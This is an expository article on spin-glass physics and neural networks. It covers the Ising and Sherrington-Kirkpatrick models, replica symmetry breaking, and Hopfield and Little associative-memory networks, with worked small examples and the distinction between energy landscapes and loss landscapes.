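# Spin-Glass Models of Neural Networks from Hopfield to Deep Learning, and What They Explained About Training

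## Spins, spin glasses and two kinds of landscape

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atomic magnets freeze at low temperature in directions that follow no regular pattern. Physicists developed a theory of these materials in the 1970s, and it also applies to many other large collections of simple units that influence one another in conflicting ways, including networks of neurons. Physicists began describing neural networks as magnets in 1974, and in 1985 they began using spin-glass theory to calculate how many memories a network can store and what happens to those memories when it stores too many.

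By the late 1980s physicists were also treating learning itself as a problem in statistical mechanics. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) modelled the training error of a deep network as the energy of a spin glass. They named older spin-glass work on neural networks as a forerunner, but said that none of the studies they cited had used the theory to explain how a network can be optimised when its error function has so many hills and valleys.

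### Spins, energy and temperature

Each atom in a magnetic material acts like a tiny bar magnet, which physicists call a spin. According to Redner's *On the Simplest (and Perhaps Too Simple) Solvable Model*, two influences decide whether the whole material is magnetic. Interactions between spins tend to line them up, and heat shakes them out of line. In the simplest model of this, the Ising model, a spin has only two possible values, +1 (up) and -1 (down). The same values can represent a neuron that fires and one that is silent.

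A function called the Hamiltonian gives the energy of every configuration of the spins. For N Ising spins that act on one another in pairs it is

$$H(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where the coupling $J_{ij}$ is the strength with which spins i and j act on each other. If the coupling is positive, the pair has lower energy when the two spins agree. If it is negative, the pair has lower energy when they differ. A material in which all couplings are positive is a ferromagnet, and it has two configurations of lowest energy, all spins up and all spins down.

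At zero temperature the spins flip only when a flip lowers the energy, so they come to rest in a configuration that no single flip can improve. At a temperature T above zero they keep moving, and the chance of finding them in configuration s follows the Boltzmann distribution:

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-H(s)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s} e^{-H(s)/T}$$

The units here make Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. The partition function Z is a sum over all $2^N$ configurations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lowering the temperature makes two spins with a coupling of 1 more likely to agree. They agree with probability $1/(1+e^{-2/T})$, which is 55% at T = 10, 88% at T = 1 and more than 99.9% at T = 0.25. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (Sompolinsky, 1988) explains that in a neural network T measures the random noise in the neurons' responses, rather than physical temperature.

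Physicists usually work with the free energy, $F = -T \ln Z$, rather than with Z itself. The free energy equals the average energy minus T times the entropy, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of configurations among which the system moves. At high temperature the entropy term dominates and the system wanders among the many disordered configurations, whereas at low temperature the energy term dominates and the system stays in configurations of low energy. Derivatives of F give measurable quantities such as the magnetisation, so "solving" a model means finding its free energy per spin as N grows without limit.

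The limit of large N also matters because it can keep a system in one valley of its energy surface. A finite system eventually leaves any valley, but if the barriers around the valley grow with N, the chance of escape can vanish as N grows. Each such valley then counts as a separate state of the material, and a ferromagnet has two of these states. In Sompolinsky's account, a spin glass has an enormous number of local minima behind high barriers, and on cooling it usually gets stuck in one that lies above the lowest energy.

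### Disorder and frustration

The study of spin glasses began with alloys such as gold with a little iron and copper with a little manganese. In 1972 Cannella and Mydosh reported that the response of such an alloy to a weak magnetic field peaks sharply at a definite temperature. Such a peak is a sign of a phase transition, but nobody could find a regular magnetic pattern below that temperature.

Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, traces the trouble to the positions of the iron atoms, which sit at random places in the gold. The gold carries an interaction between them whose sign changes with distance, so some pairs of spins have lower energy when they agree and others when they differ, in no regular pattern. The atoms cannot move in the time the spins take to flip. Physicists use the term quenched disorder for randomness that stays fixed in this way while other variables change.

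When couplings have random signs, they can conflict, so that no configuration satisfies them all. Suppose three spins have couplings of +1 between A and B, +1 between B and C, and -1 between A and C. The first two couplings favour A = B and B = C, which together imply A = C, but the third favours A and C being opposite. Of the eight possible configurations, six satisfy two couplings and break one, for an energy of -1, and the other two break all three, for an energy of +3. If all the couplings were +1, two configurations would have an energy of -3 and the other six an energy of +1. The conflict therefore raises the lowest energy from -3 to -1 and increases the number of lowest-energy configurations from two to six.

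Spins are frustrated when their couplings cannot all be satisfied at once. Parisi illustrates this with a dinner party where John wants to sit with Fred and Fred with Bob, but John and Bob cannot stand each other. Sherrington's lectures *Spin Glasses* (1998) give the general rule that a closed loop of Ising spins cannot satisfy all its couplings if an odd number of them are negative. A large disordered magnet contains a huge number of such loops, and flipping a spin to repair one may spoil several others.

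How can one tell a magnet that has frozen in a random-looking arrangement from one that is simply disordered? The average over all the spins is zero in both. Edwards and Anderson (1975), in *Theory of spin glasses*, proposed to look at a single spin twice, with a long time in between. In a frozen magnet it will probably still point the same way. For Ising spins, the corresponding measure is

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \langle s_i\rangle^2$$

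where the angle brackets denote the average over thermal motion. This order parameter q is zero while the spins tumble freely, rises above zero when they freeze, and reaches 1 in the original theory at zero temperature. Edwards and Anderson remarked in passing that there would be many frozen arrangements, each a local minimum out of reach of the others, and set the matter aside as irrelevant to their argument. Much of the theory that followed is about those minima.

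### The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

In the simplest lattice version of the Edwards-Anderson model, only neighbouring spins interact. That is realistic and very hard to solve. Later in the same year Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (1975), in *Solvable model of a spin-glass*, removed the geometry. In their model, known as the SK model, every spin interacts with every other, whatever the distance, and this is all that "infinite-range" means. The energy is the pair Hamiltonian above, with couplings drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution:

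$$H_{\rm SK}(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j, \qquad J_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

The variance of 1/N keeps the model sensible as it grows. Each spin receives a push from N - 1 others. The pushes have random signs, so their sum is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the size of one of them, and since each has a size of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ the total stays near 1 however large the system. With a fixed variance the total push would grow with N, and no fixed temperature could compete with it. (The 1975 model also allows the couplings a small average above zero. If that average is large enough, the system becomes a ferromagnet.)

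No real magnet is connected this way, but the assumption is useful because a spin that receives a very large number of tiny pushes responds only to a few collective quantities, so a handful of equations can replace N of them. The assumption is still a simplification for neurons, but it is more realistic for them than for atoms because a neuron in the cortex connects to about 10,000 others, by Sompolinsky's figure.

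### Copies of the same system

Each draw of the couplings gives a different magnet with a different $Z$. Theorists want an answer for the typical magnet, so they average over the draws, but the answer depends on which quantity they average. The free energy per spin is nearly the same in every large sample, so its average describes any one of them fairly well. A few rare samples, however, can dominate the average of $Z$. Suppose $\ln Z$ is 10 in ninety-nine samples and 30 in the hundredth. The average of $\ln Z$ is 10.2, close to the typical value, but the logarithm of the average $Z$ is about 25.4, which matches none of the samples.

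Unfortunately the useless average is the easy one. Z is a sum of exponentials in which the random couplings appear linearly, and the average of the exponential of a Gaussian variable is a textbook formula. The logarithm of a sum of $2^N$ terms does not split into separate pieces, so the formula cannot be applied inside it. The replica method gets round this with one identity:

$$\ln Z = \lim_{n\to 0} \frac{Z^n - 1}{n}$$

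If n is a whole number, $Z^n$ is the partition function of n copies (replicas) of the same magnet, all with the same couplings, and it is again a sum of exponentials. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, go through the steps that follow. Averaging over the couplings removes the randomness and leaves in its place an attraction between the copies. They attract because they share their couplings, and so favour the same configurations, whichever those happen to be. The strength of the attraction depends only on the overlaps between copies,

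$$Q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^a s_i^b$$

where a and b label two copies. An overlap of 1 means that the copies are identical, and 0 that they agree on half of their spins, as two random configurations would. Against the attraction works entropy, since far more sets of configurations have small overlaps than large ones. For large N the balance between the two fixes the overlaps. Only then does the theorist let n, until now a whole number of copies, shrink to zero. Parisi calls the procedure an "outrageous trick", and admits that physicists often do illegal manipulations of this sort in the hope that the result survives them.

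### Less than one configuration

To finish the calculation one must know what the overlaps look like. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick took the natural course. The copies are interchangeable labels, so they gave every pair of different copies the same overlap, q. This is the replica-symmetric assumption, and it leads to a single equation for q:

$$q = \left\langle \tanh^2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{q}\,z}{T}\right)\right\rangle_z$$

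where z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Above T = 1 the only solution is q = 0. Below T = 1 a second solution rises smoothly from zero, and the spins freeze. So far this is a respectable theory of a spin glass.

At low temperature, though, the entropy came out negative. This is impossible for Ising spins, because their entropy at zero temperature is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy configurations, and there is always at least one. *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (2014) gives the exact value in the replica-symmetric solution as $-1/(2\pi)$, or about -0.16, per spin. Parisi recalls that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick stressed the problem in their 1975 paper, and it meant the solution contained a subtle mistake. Two years later, de Almeida and Thouless found that the algebra was right but the assumption of equal overlaps was wrong. Below the freezing temperature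 that solution is unstable, because small differences between the overlaps grow.

In 1979, Parisi addressed this problem by dividing the copies into groups, with a larger overlap within a group than between groups. Theorists call this replica symmetry breaking. In the limit, the size of a group had to be a number between 0 and 1, which makes no sense as a count. Even so, one level of grouping moved the entropy at zero temperature from -0.16 to -0.01. According to Parisi, the referee of that first paper thought the approach made no sense but approved it because the numbers were reasonable. Dividing the groups into smaller groups, and repeating this without end, brought the entropy to exactly 0.

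The physical meaning of Parisi's nested groups became clear only some years later. They describe the distribution of the overlap between two configurations drawn independently from the Boltzmann distribution of one magnet with fixed couplings. If the magnet has a single valley, the overlap is always the same, which was implicit in the replica-symmetric assumption. Below its freezing temperature, the SK model has many valleys, and the overlap depends on which valleys the two configurations fall in.

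The valleys also form a hierarchy. One can place them at the tips of a family tree, where two valleys overlap more if their common ancestor is more recent. Mathematicians call this arrangement ultrametric, and Sherrington gives the test for it, which is that among any three states, the two smallest of the three overlaps are equal. It is odd that couplings drawn with no structure produce a tree, and Parisi's first reaction to the results was that the theory must be wrong.

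Guerra and Talagrand proved the formula for the free energy in the 2000s by other means, and Panchenko later proved the tree structure. The formula puts the lowest energy of the SK model at about -0.7632 per spin, based on the figure that Montanari (2026) quotes in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*. No one had yet made the manipulation of copies rigorous when Parisi wrote up the lecture, so a replica calculation for a new model remains a well-tested heuristic until someone checks it independently.

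The SK model has a serious flaw as a memory. A very small change in the temperature or the couplings moves its low-energy valleys to quite different places, as Advani and colleagues point out. With purely random couplings, a network has many stable states, but there is no way to choose where they are. Memory needs couplings that are designed or shaped by experience, as in the Hopfield model.

### Two landscapes

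The spins in the theory need not represent neurons. The theory requires many variables that change, random quantities that stay fixed while they do, and an energy that depends on both. A neural network can meet these requirements in two ways because its parts change at different speeds. Advani and colleagues note that neural activity in the brain changes over milliseconds, while the connections stay almost constant. The connections change over seconds, minutes or longer, in response to experience whose statistics may stay constant for even longer.

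On the fast scale, the neuron states are the spins and the weights are the quenched disorder. The network starts in some pattern of activity, and its neurons flip until the pattern stops changing. The energy landscape is the energy as a function of the neuron states, and one can use the theory to calculate how many local minima it has and whether any of them resembles a memory.

On the slow scale, the weights take the role of the spins, and the data become the disorder. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) discusses the simplest example, a single artificial neuron with N weights, each +1 or -1. The neuron receives a training example made of N numbers, multiplies each by its weight, and outputs the sign of the sum. The energy of a set of weights is the number of training examples the neuron gets wrong. These weights are literally Ising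 spins, and the Boltzmann distribution at zero temperature gives nonzero probability only to the sets of weights that make the fewest errors. Machine-learning researchers call this energy the loss, and they call the loss as a function of the weights the loss landscape. Most trained networks have real-valued weights, which require different mathematics, but the weights still act as the spins and the data as the disorder.

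| | Energy landscape | Loss landscape |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The neuron states | The weights |
| What is fixed | The weights | The training data |
| What the energy is | The Hamiltonian of the neuron states | The error on the training data |
| What a minimum means | A pattern of activity in which the network comes to rest, perhaps a memory | A set of weights that no small change improves, where training may stop |

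The words "energy", "minimum" and "spin glass" appear in both columns, so it is easy to apply a result about one landscape to the other without noticing. A proof that a network's activity has very many resting states does not directly show whether training will get stuck. The two landscapes also differ in what makes a minimum good. Lower is better in the loss landscape, at least for the training data, but in the energy landscape a network can recall a memory from a valley that is not the lowest, and a deeper valley may correspond to no memory.

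The same network can have both landscapes, and training then reshapes the energy landscape by changing the weights. A feedforward network, the kind that Choromanska and colleagues analysed, has a loss landscape but no energy landscape in this sense, because signals pass once from input to output and the neurons never settle into a stable state.

Physicists in the 1980s knew the difference. Sompolinsky's 1988 survey for *Physics Today* first treats the recall of memories, where the couplings are quenched and the neurons change. In a separate part on "exploring the space of synapses", the couplings change instead, and they have an energy that works like a cost function. For storing memories, this second energy could be quite smooth, with no local minima to trap a search that always moves downhill. For harder tasks, Sompolinsky expected complicated surfaces with many local minima, at least in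 large networks, and called the usefulness of downhill search on them an important open problem.

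## From neurons to an Ising Hamiltonian, 1974 to 1985

Little (1974), in *The Existence of Persistent States in the Brain*, asked how a pattern of activity can last for seconds in a brain whose neurons recover from firing within a few milliseconds. An animal fleeing a predator, for example, must keep one aim for several minutes. Little, a physicist at Stanford University, saw a resemblance to magnets, where an atom may act only on its neighbours, yet at low temperature the spins at opposite ends of a large crystal point the same way.

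### Little's clock

All the neurons in Little's model update together, at the ticks of a common clock. Neuron i has the value +1 if it fired at the last tick and -1 if it did not. Every neuron that fired raises or lowers the electrical potential of the neurons it connects to, and these contributions add up to a total $V_i$ for neuron i. The neuron then fires at the next tick with probability

$$P(\text{fire}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (V_i - V_0)}}$$

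where $V_0$ is a threshold. If β is large, the neuron fires almost exactly when the total exceeds the threshold, and if β is small, its firing is close to a coin toss. In a magnet the same parameter is the inverse of the temperature.

The network's state at one time step determines the probability of every possible state at the next. Little collected these probabilities in a $2^N \times 2^N$ matrix, which closely resembles in form a matrix from the theory of the Ising model. The Ising matrix relates one row of atoms in a crystal to the next. Time steps in the network take the place of these rows, so alignment across a large crystal corresponds to activity that persists in time.

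Whether activity persists depends on the largest eigenvalues of the matrix. Repeated multiplication by the matrix erases every trace of the starting state if one eigenvalue is clearly the largest, but a trace remains for a long time if the top two are almost equal. Little estimated that a few seconds correspond to about a thousand ticks, and that for a trace to last that long, the two eigenvalues must agree to within a small fraction of a percent.

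Little tried this on four neurons, each with a threshold of 2 and each adding 1 to the potential of all four when it fires. If all four have just fired, the formula gives each a 60% chance of firing again at β = 0.2 and a 99.995% chance at β = 5. The network lost its starting state at β = 0.2 but retained some information about it at β = 5, and the change occurred at about β = 1.

In this analogy, the magnet corresponds to the network's history, with one row of spins for each time step, rather than to the network itself. Little also had no method for choosing connections that would make a particular pattern persist.

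### Couplings made from patterns

Such a method already existed. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a pattern of activity changes the connections between neurons in ways that make the pattern more stable. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, changed each weight in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it connects. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, also credits Shun-ichi Amari and Teuvo Kohonen with important early work on associative memories, some of it on recurrent networks, whose connections form closed loops. Dehghani therefore considers it wrong to date either associative memory or recurrent networks from Hopfield.

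For p patterns, the simplest version of the Hebb rule multiplies the values of two neurons in each pattern, adds up the products and divides by N:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i^{1}\xi_j^{1} + \xi_i^{2}\xi_j^{2} + \cdots + \xi_i^{p}\xi_j^{p}}{N} \quad (i \neq j)$$

Here $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ, either +1 or -1. The coupling of a neuron to itself is zero. Each pattern adds 1/N to the coupling between two neurons if their values in it match and subtracts 1/N if they differ. The coupling between two neurons therefore depends only on how often their values match, and each pattern needs to be presented only once. Sompolinsky lists both properties among the rule's attractions. The couplings are also symmetric ($J_{ij} = J_{ji}$) because $\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu} = \xi_j^{\mu}\xi_i^{\mu}$.

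The same couplings appeared in a paper about magnets that mentions no neurons at all. Pastur and Figotin, in *Theory of Disordered Spin Systems* (1978), wanted a spin glass that they could solve exactly, since the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick solution had given an impossible negative entropy. They attached random numbers to the atoms and made each coupling a sum of products of these numbers, divided by N. With the Hebb rule above, the energy becomes

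$$H(s) = -\frac{N}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p} m_\mu^2 + \frac{p}{2}, \qquad m_\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \xi_i^{\mu} s_i$$

Here $m_\mu$ is the overlap between the current state and pattern μ, calculated like the overlap between two copies of a magnet. It is -1 if every spin is reversed relative to the pattern. The constant p/2 removes the coupling of each spin to itself. The energy of the $2^N$ configurations depends on only the p overlaps, so Pastur and Figotin could calculate the free energy rigorously for fixed p without using replicas.

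They called a state a spin glass if its spins are frozen but average to zero over the whole material. A network that has perfectly recalled a random pattern fits that description, since about half of its neurons are +1 and half are -1. Later neural network researchers call this a retrieval state and use "spin-glass state" only for frozen states that match no pattern.

### Hopfield's memory

According to Bovier and Gayrard's *Hopfield Models as Generalized Random Mean Field Models* (1997), John Hopfield arrived at the model independently of Pastur and Figotin and was interested mainly in its dynamics. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), Hopfield wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from part of it, such as the full reference to a scientific paper from a surname and a year, even if the surname contained a mistake. He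 noted that any physical system with many stable states can do this, provided one can choose where those states are. The partial information sets the starting state, and the system's motion fills in the rest.

Hopfield's neurons update one at a time, at random moments. Hopfield saw no evidence for a clock that synchronises the whole brain, and argued that delays in nerve signals would prevent the brain from using one. When neuron i updates, it takes the sign of its field, which is the sum of the inputs from all the other neurons:

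$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(h_i)$$

If the field is zero, the neuron stays as it is. (Hopfield wrote the two states of a neuron as 0 and 1, but the mathematics is simpler with -1 and +1.)

Under the Hebb rule, when the network's state is identical to pattern 1, the field on neuron i is close to $\xi_i^1$, the value the neuron already has, plus a contribution from the other patterns. For random patterns, this contribution is roughly $\sqrt{p/N}$ in size. It vanishes as N grows with p fixed, so every neuron keeps its value and the pattern is stable. If p grows in proportion to N, the contribution remains, and the model becomes much harder to solve.

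Hopfield tested the idea by simulating a network of 30 neurons that stored five random patterns. About 85% of the runs from random starting states ended in one of the patterns or its reverse. Another 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When a run began from a stored pattern with up to five neurons changed, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. With twelve changed, it did so about 20% of the time, twice as often as chance.

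### Why the energy never rises

Hopfield used an energy function to explain why the network comes to rest. This function is the pair Hamiltonian of the Ising model, with the network's weights as the couplings.

Suppose that neuron i updates and all the others stay fixed. The only terms that can change are those that contain $s_i$, and together they equal $-s_i h_i$. This step requires symmetric couplings. The energy contains one number for each pair of neurons, so that number must describe both the effect of j on i and the effect of i on j. The field $h_i$ does not depend on $s_i$ itself, because no neuron has a coupling to itself. Reversing the neuron from $s_i$ to $-s_i$ therefore changes the energy by

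$$\Delta H = 2\, s_i h_i$$

where $s_i$ is the value before the flip. The neuron flips only if its value and its field have opposite signs, in which case the product $s_i h_i$ is negative and the energy falls by $2|h_i|$. If the neuron does not flip, the energy stays the same. No update can raise it.

Every flip lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a configuration it has left. Because it has a finite number of configurations, it must eventually stop at a local minimum of the energy, where every neuron is aligned with its field. Hopfield described this case as "isomorphic with an Ising model". Here the network itself corresponds to the magnet, whereas in Little's analogy the network's history did.

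The proof fails if the neurons update together. Take two neurons with a coupling of 1, one at +1 and the other at -1. Each neuron's field equals the other's value, so if both update at once, they swap values and keep swapping forever. If they update one at a time, the first to update takes the other's value, and neither changes again.

### Two patterns in eight neurons

A network of eight neurons storing two patterns is small enough to check by hand. In the first pattern, all eight neurons are +1. In the second, the first four are +1 and the last four are -1. Two neurons in the same half agree in both patterns, so the Hebb rule gives them a coupling of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. Two neurons in different halves agree in one pattern and differ in the other, so their coupling is 1/8 - 1/8 = 0, and the network splits into two separate groups of four.

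Each half contains six pairs, so in the first pattern twelve pairs contribute -1/4 each and the energy is -3. Flipping the first neuron to -1 breaks its three couplings and raises the energy to -1.5. When this neuron next updates, its field is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which is positive, so it returns to +1 and the energy falls by 2 × 0.75, back to -3. While the first neuron is wrong, the other three neurons in that half have a field of 0.25, which is still positive, so they stay at +1.

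Flipping more neurons in the first half leads step by step from the first pattern to the reverse of the second:

| State | Overlap with pattern 1 | Overlap with pattern 2 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++++ ++++ | 1 | 0 | -3 |
| -+++ ++++ | 0.75 | -0.25 | -1.5 |
| --++ ++++ | 0.5 | -0.5 | -1 |
| ---+ ++++ | 0.25 | -0.75 | -1.5 |
| ---- ++++ | 0 | -1 | -3 |

The middle row shows the state at the top of the energy barrier. Each of the four neurons in the first half now has the opposite sign to its field, which has a strength of 0.25, so the network's final state depends on which of them updates first. The network corrects a single error, but with two errors in the same half it may settle into a different memory.

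The energy is lowest when the neurons agree within each half. This gives four ground states, the two patterns and their reverses. A pattern and its reverse have the same energy because the energy contains only products of two spins, which do not change when every spin flips. In general, p patterns give 2p ground states.

A network that stores two random patterns has couplings of both signs, but no loop of them is frustrated. Frustration can appear when a third pattern is stored. For example, three neurons could have the values (+, +, -), (+, -, +) and (-, +, +) across the three patterns. Any two of these neurons agree in one pattern and differ in two, so all three couplings are -1/N and the loop they form is frustrated.

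### Noise and detailed balance

Hopfield's proof assumes that neurons follow their fields without error. In *Spin-glass models of neural networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) extended the theory to noisy neurons, for both Hopfield's model and Little's. They stated that the long-time behaviour of both models is "governed by the statistical mechanics of infinite-range Ising spin-glass Hamiltonians". This means that each model has an energy function in which the neurons are treated as spins that all interact through fixed random couplings, and one can use the equilibrium theory of that magnet to find where the neurons will settle.

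The step from neurons to equilibrium depends on how the noise enters. Let the updating neuron take the value +1 with probability

$$P(s_i = +1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2h_i/T}}$$

and -1 otherwise. At T = 0 this is Hopfield's rule. Compare two configurations, a and b, that are the same except that neuron i is -1 in a and +1 in b. The field on it is the same in both, and the energy of b is lower than that of a by $2h_i$. The rule makes the move from a to b more likely than the move from b to a by a factor of $e^{2h_i/T}$. In the Boltzmann distribution, b is more probable than a by exactly the same factor. It follows that

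$$P(a)\,W(a \to b) = P(b)\,W(b \to a)$$

where W is the probability of a move in one update and P is the Boltzmann probability. Physicists call this condition detailed balance. Imagine a very large collection of copies of the network, spread over the configurations according to the Boltzmann distribution. As many copies move from a to b as from b to a, so the distribution stays as it is.

That makes the Boltzmann distribution a stationary distribution of the network. Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, points out that at any temperature above zero a network can get from any configuration to any other in at most N updates. The network therefore has only one stationary distribution and approaches it from every starting configuration.

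In the eight-neuron network at T = 0.5, updating the flipped neuron repairs the single error above with a probability of 95.3%, and updating the same neuron in the intact pattern creates the error with a probability of 4.7%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 20, which matches $e^{1.5/0.5}$, where 1.5 is the energy difference between the two states.

### The energy of parallel updates

Little's neurons move all at once, so a step can lead from any configuration s to any other configuration s'. The probability of a step is a product over the neurons:

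$$W(s \to s') = \prod_i \frac{e^{s_i' h_i(s)/T}}{2\cosh\left(h_i(s)/T\right)}$$

The ordinary Ising energy does not satisfy detailed balance with these steps. To find the energy that does, note that the numerators multiply to $\exp\left(\sum_{ij} J_{ij} s_i' s_j/T\right)$, which is unchanged when s and s' trade places, as long as the couplings are symmetric. Only the denominators spoil the balance. A stationary probability proportional to the product of the denominators cancels them, and this corresponds to the Hamiltonian

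$$H_{\rm Little}(s) = -T\sum_i \ln\left[2\cosh\left(\frac{h_i(s)}{T}\right)\right]$$

This function is still an energy of Ising spins that all interact, but it is unusual because it depends on temperature. Cooling the network therefore changes both the noise and the shape of the energy landscape. A year before the paper by Amit and colleagues, Peretto's *Collective properties of neural networks* (1984) had treated a neural network as a random process and used its stationary solution to identify the Hamiltonian.

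The two energies can give very different results. Under Hopfield's updates at T = 1, the two neurons with a coupling of 1 agree 88% of the time. In Little's version, each field has the same strength in all four configurations, so $H_{\rm Little}$ is constant and the neurons agree only half the time. It is therefore not obvious that large networks of the two kinds store memories in the same way. Hopfield had seen only a "limited formal similarity" between the models, but allowed that they might have a deeper connection.

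### Results for a fixed number of patterns

Amit and colleagues solved both models for fixed p as N goes to infinity. Suppose the network has an overlap m with one pattern and none with the others. Van Hemmen and Kuhn (1986), in *Nonlinear Neural Networks*, show how to find m by counting states in a ferromagnet where every spin interacts equally with every other. The same calculation applies here because the problem becomes that ferromagnet if we count each neuron as "up" when it matches the pattern.

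The energy is $-Nm^2/2$, apart from the constant, and the number of configurations with overlap m is about $e^{NS(m)}$, where

$$S(m) = -\frac{1+m}{2}\ln\frac{1+m}{2} - \frac{1-m}{2}\ln\frac{1-m}{2}$$

The total probability of an overlap m is therefore proportional to $\exp\left\{N\left[m^2/(2T) + S(m)\right]\right\}$. Since N multiplies the whole bracket, a large network almost always has an overlap that makes the bracket as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives

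$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{m}{T}\right)$$

At T = 1 or above, the only solution is m = 0 and the network retrieves no stored pattern. Below T = 1, the equation also has a positive solution and a negative one of equal size. At T = 0.9 the positive solution gives an overlap of about 0.53, which leaves 24% of the neurons wrong at any moment. At T = 0.5 the overlap is about 0.96, and 2% are wrong. The number of patterns does not appear in the equation, and van Hemmen and Kuhn note that the transition temperature does not depend on that number.

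Below the transition there are 2p ground states, one for each of the p patterns and one for each pattern's reverse. Physicists call them Mattis states, after Daniel Mattis. Each matches its own pattern or reverse as closely as the noise allows and has no overlap with the other patterns.

The parallel updates of Little's model lead to the same states as Hopfield's. For Hebb couplings, the numerator in the step probability is approximately $\exp\left(N\sum_\mu m_\mu m'_\mu/T\right)$, where $m$ and $m'$ are the overlaps before and after an update. The product $m m'$ is at most $(m^2 + m'^2)/2$, with equality only when $m = m'$. The most probable pair of successive states therefore has equal overlaps, and finding them means solving Hopfield's problem twice. This explains why Amit and colleagues found that the two models have identical long-time behaviour at all temperatures below the transition.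 The argument requires a large $N$, so it doesn't apply to the two neurons that kept swapping values.

### Mixtures of memories

Some mixtures of the patterns are also stable states. In one such mixture, each neuron takes the value it has in at least two of three patterns. A neuron differs from the first pattern only when the second and third both differ from it, which happens in a quarter of cases for random patterns. The overlap with each of the three patterns is thus 3/4 - 1/4 = 1/2. The field on each neuron is half the sum of its three pattern values, which always has the sign of the majority. Every neuron therefore has the same sign as its field, so without noise the mixture is stable. Its energy is about -3N/8, compared with -N/2 for a pure pattern. An equal mixture of two patterns is not stable in this way, because the patterns cancel at half of the neurons and the field there is zero.

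Since one can also reverse any of the three patterns before mixing, five patterns allow 80 mixtures of three, compared with ten ground states. Some of the meaningless end states in Hopfield's simulations may have been mixtures, though with only 30 neurons the patterns overlap by chance and other explanations are possible. Sompolinsky notes that the number of mixtures rises very quickly as patterns are added, and that they shrink the region around each memory from which the network can recover the pattern.

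Moderate noise makes the network's memory more reliable because it can remove the mixture states. Amit and colleagues found that mixture states are stable only below T = 0.46, whereas the patterns are stable up to T = 1. At T = 0.5, a large network therefore recalls a pattern with 2% of its neurons wrong but has no stable mixtures to fall into. At T = 0, it makes no errors in a pattern but can get trapped in a mixture.

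### Why a memory lasts

The Boltzmann distribution is an odd way to describe a memory, because it gives all 2p ground states the same probability whatever the starting state was. A network that reached this distribution would move among all its memories without recalling any particular one.

With two patterns, as in the table above, the energy barrier between one memory and the next is N/4, which is 2 for eight neurons and 250 for a thousand. Above zero temperature, the relevant barrier is in free energy, and at T = 0.5 it is about 0.08N. The time to cross it grows roughly as $e^{0.16N}$, a factor of about ten million for a hundred neurons and about $10^{71}$ for a thousand. A large network therefore settles into the part of the Boltzmann distribution around one memory and stays there for any practical length of time. The claim about long-time behaviour refers to this settling, with N taken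 to infinity before the time.

The case of few patterns has firmer mathematical support than is usual in this field. Bovier and Gayrard report that Shcherbina and Tirozzi, and separately Koch, proved that the free energy of the Hopfield model equals that of the simple ferromagnet whenever p/N goes to zero as N grows. A network with few patterns behaves like a ferromagnet rather than a spin glass, but with 2p preferred directions instead of two.

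### Settling times and one-way connections

An equilibrium theory describes where a network settles but not how long it takes. For Hebb couplings without noise, the energy argument gives a crude upper limit on the number of flips. Every nonzero field is at least 1/N in size, so each flip lowers the energy by at least 2/N. The energies span at most pN/2, so the network must stop after at most $pN^2/4$ flips. For Hopfield's 30 neurons and five patterns, the limit is 1,125 flips, compared with about a billion possible configurations. It does not determine which minimum the network will reach from a given start. Bovier and Gayrard thought detailed knowledge of the equilibrium was "almost" sufficient for the main features of the long-time dynamics, but in 1997 they knew of hardly any rigorous results on the dynamics itself.

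The more serious gap is that a connection from one neuron to another in the brain seldom has a partner of equal strength in the opposite direction. Little was already reasonably certain of this in 1974. Without this symmetry the energy argument fails, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the first copies the value of the second, and the second takes the opposite of the first. If they start at (+, +) and update in turn, beginning with the second, they pass through (+, -), (-, -) and (-, +) and return to (+, +). No configuration satisfies both rules, so the neurons never come to rest, even without noise and with only one updating at a time. Asymmetric couplings also rule out detailed balance, as Coolen explains, so there is no Hamiltonian to determine the long-run behaviour.

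Hopfield thought that asymmetric couplings would do limited damage. In simulations with 30 neurons and random asymmetric couplings, the network usually settled into a stable state after about four updates per neuron. Occasionally it alternated between two states or wandered within a small region. He argued that the change in energy at each flip has two parts. One is always negative, and the other is random, with an average of zero when the couplings in the two directions are independent. The asymmetry therefore acts somewhat like a temperature.

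By 1988, Sompolinsky had reported studies in which large networks with randomly asymmetric couplings always moved chaotically, even at T = 0. Stable states may exist in a finite network, but the time needed to find one grows exponentially with N. This could explain Hopfield's results, since that time can still be short for 30 neurons. The chaos occurs whenever the asymmetric part of the field is a fixed fraction of the symmetric part, however small that fraction is.

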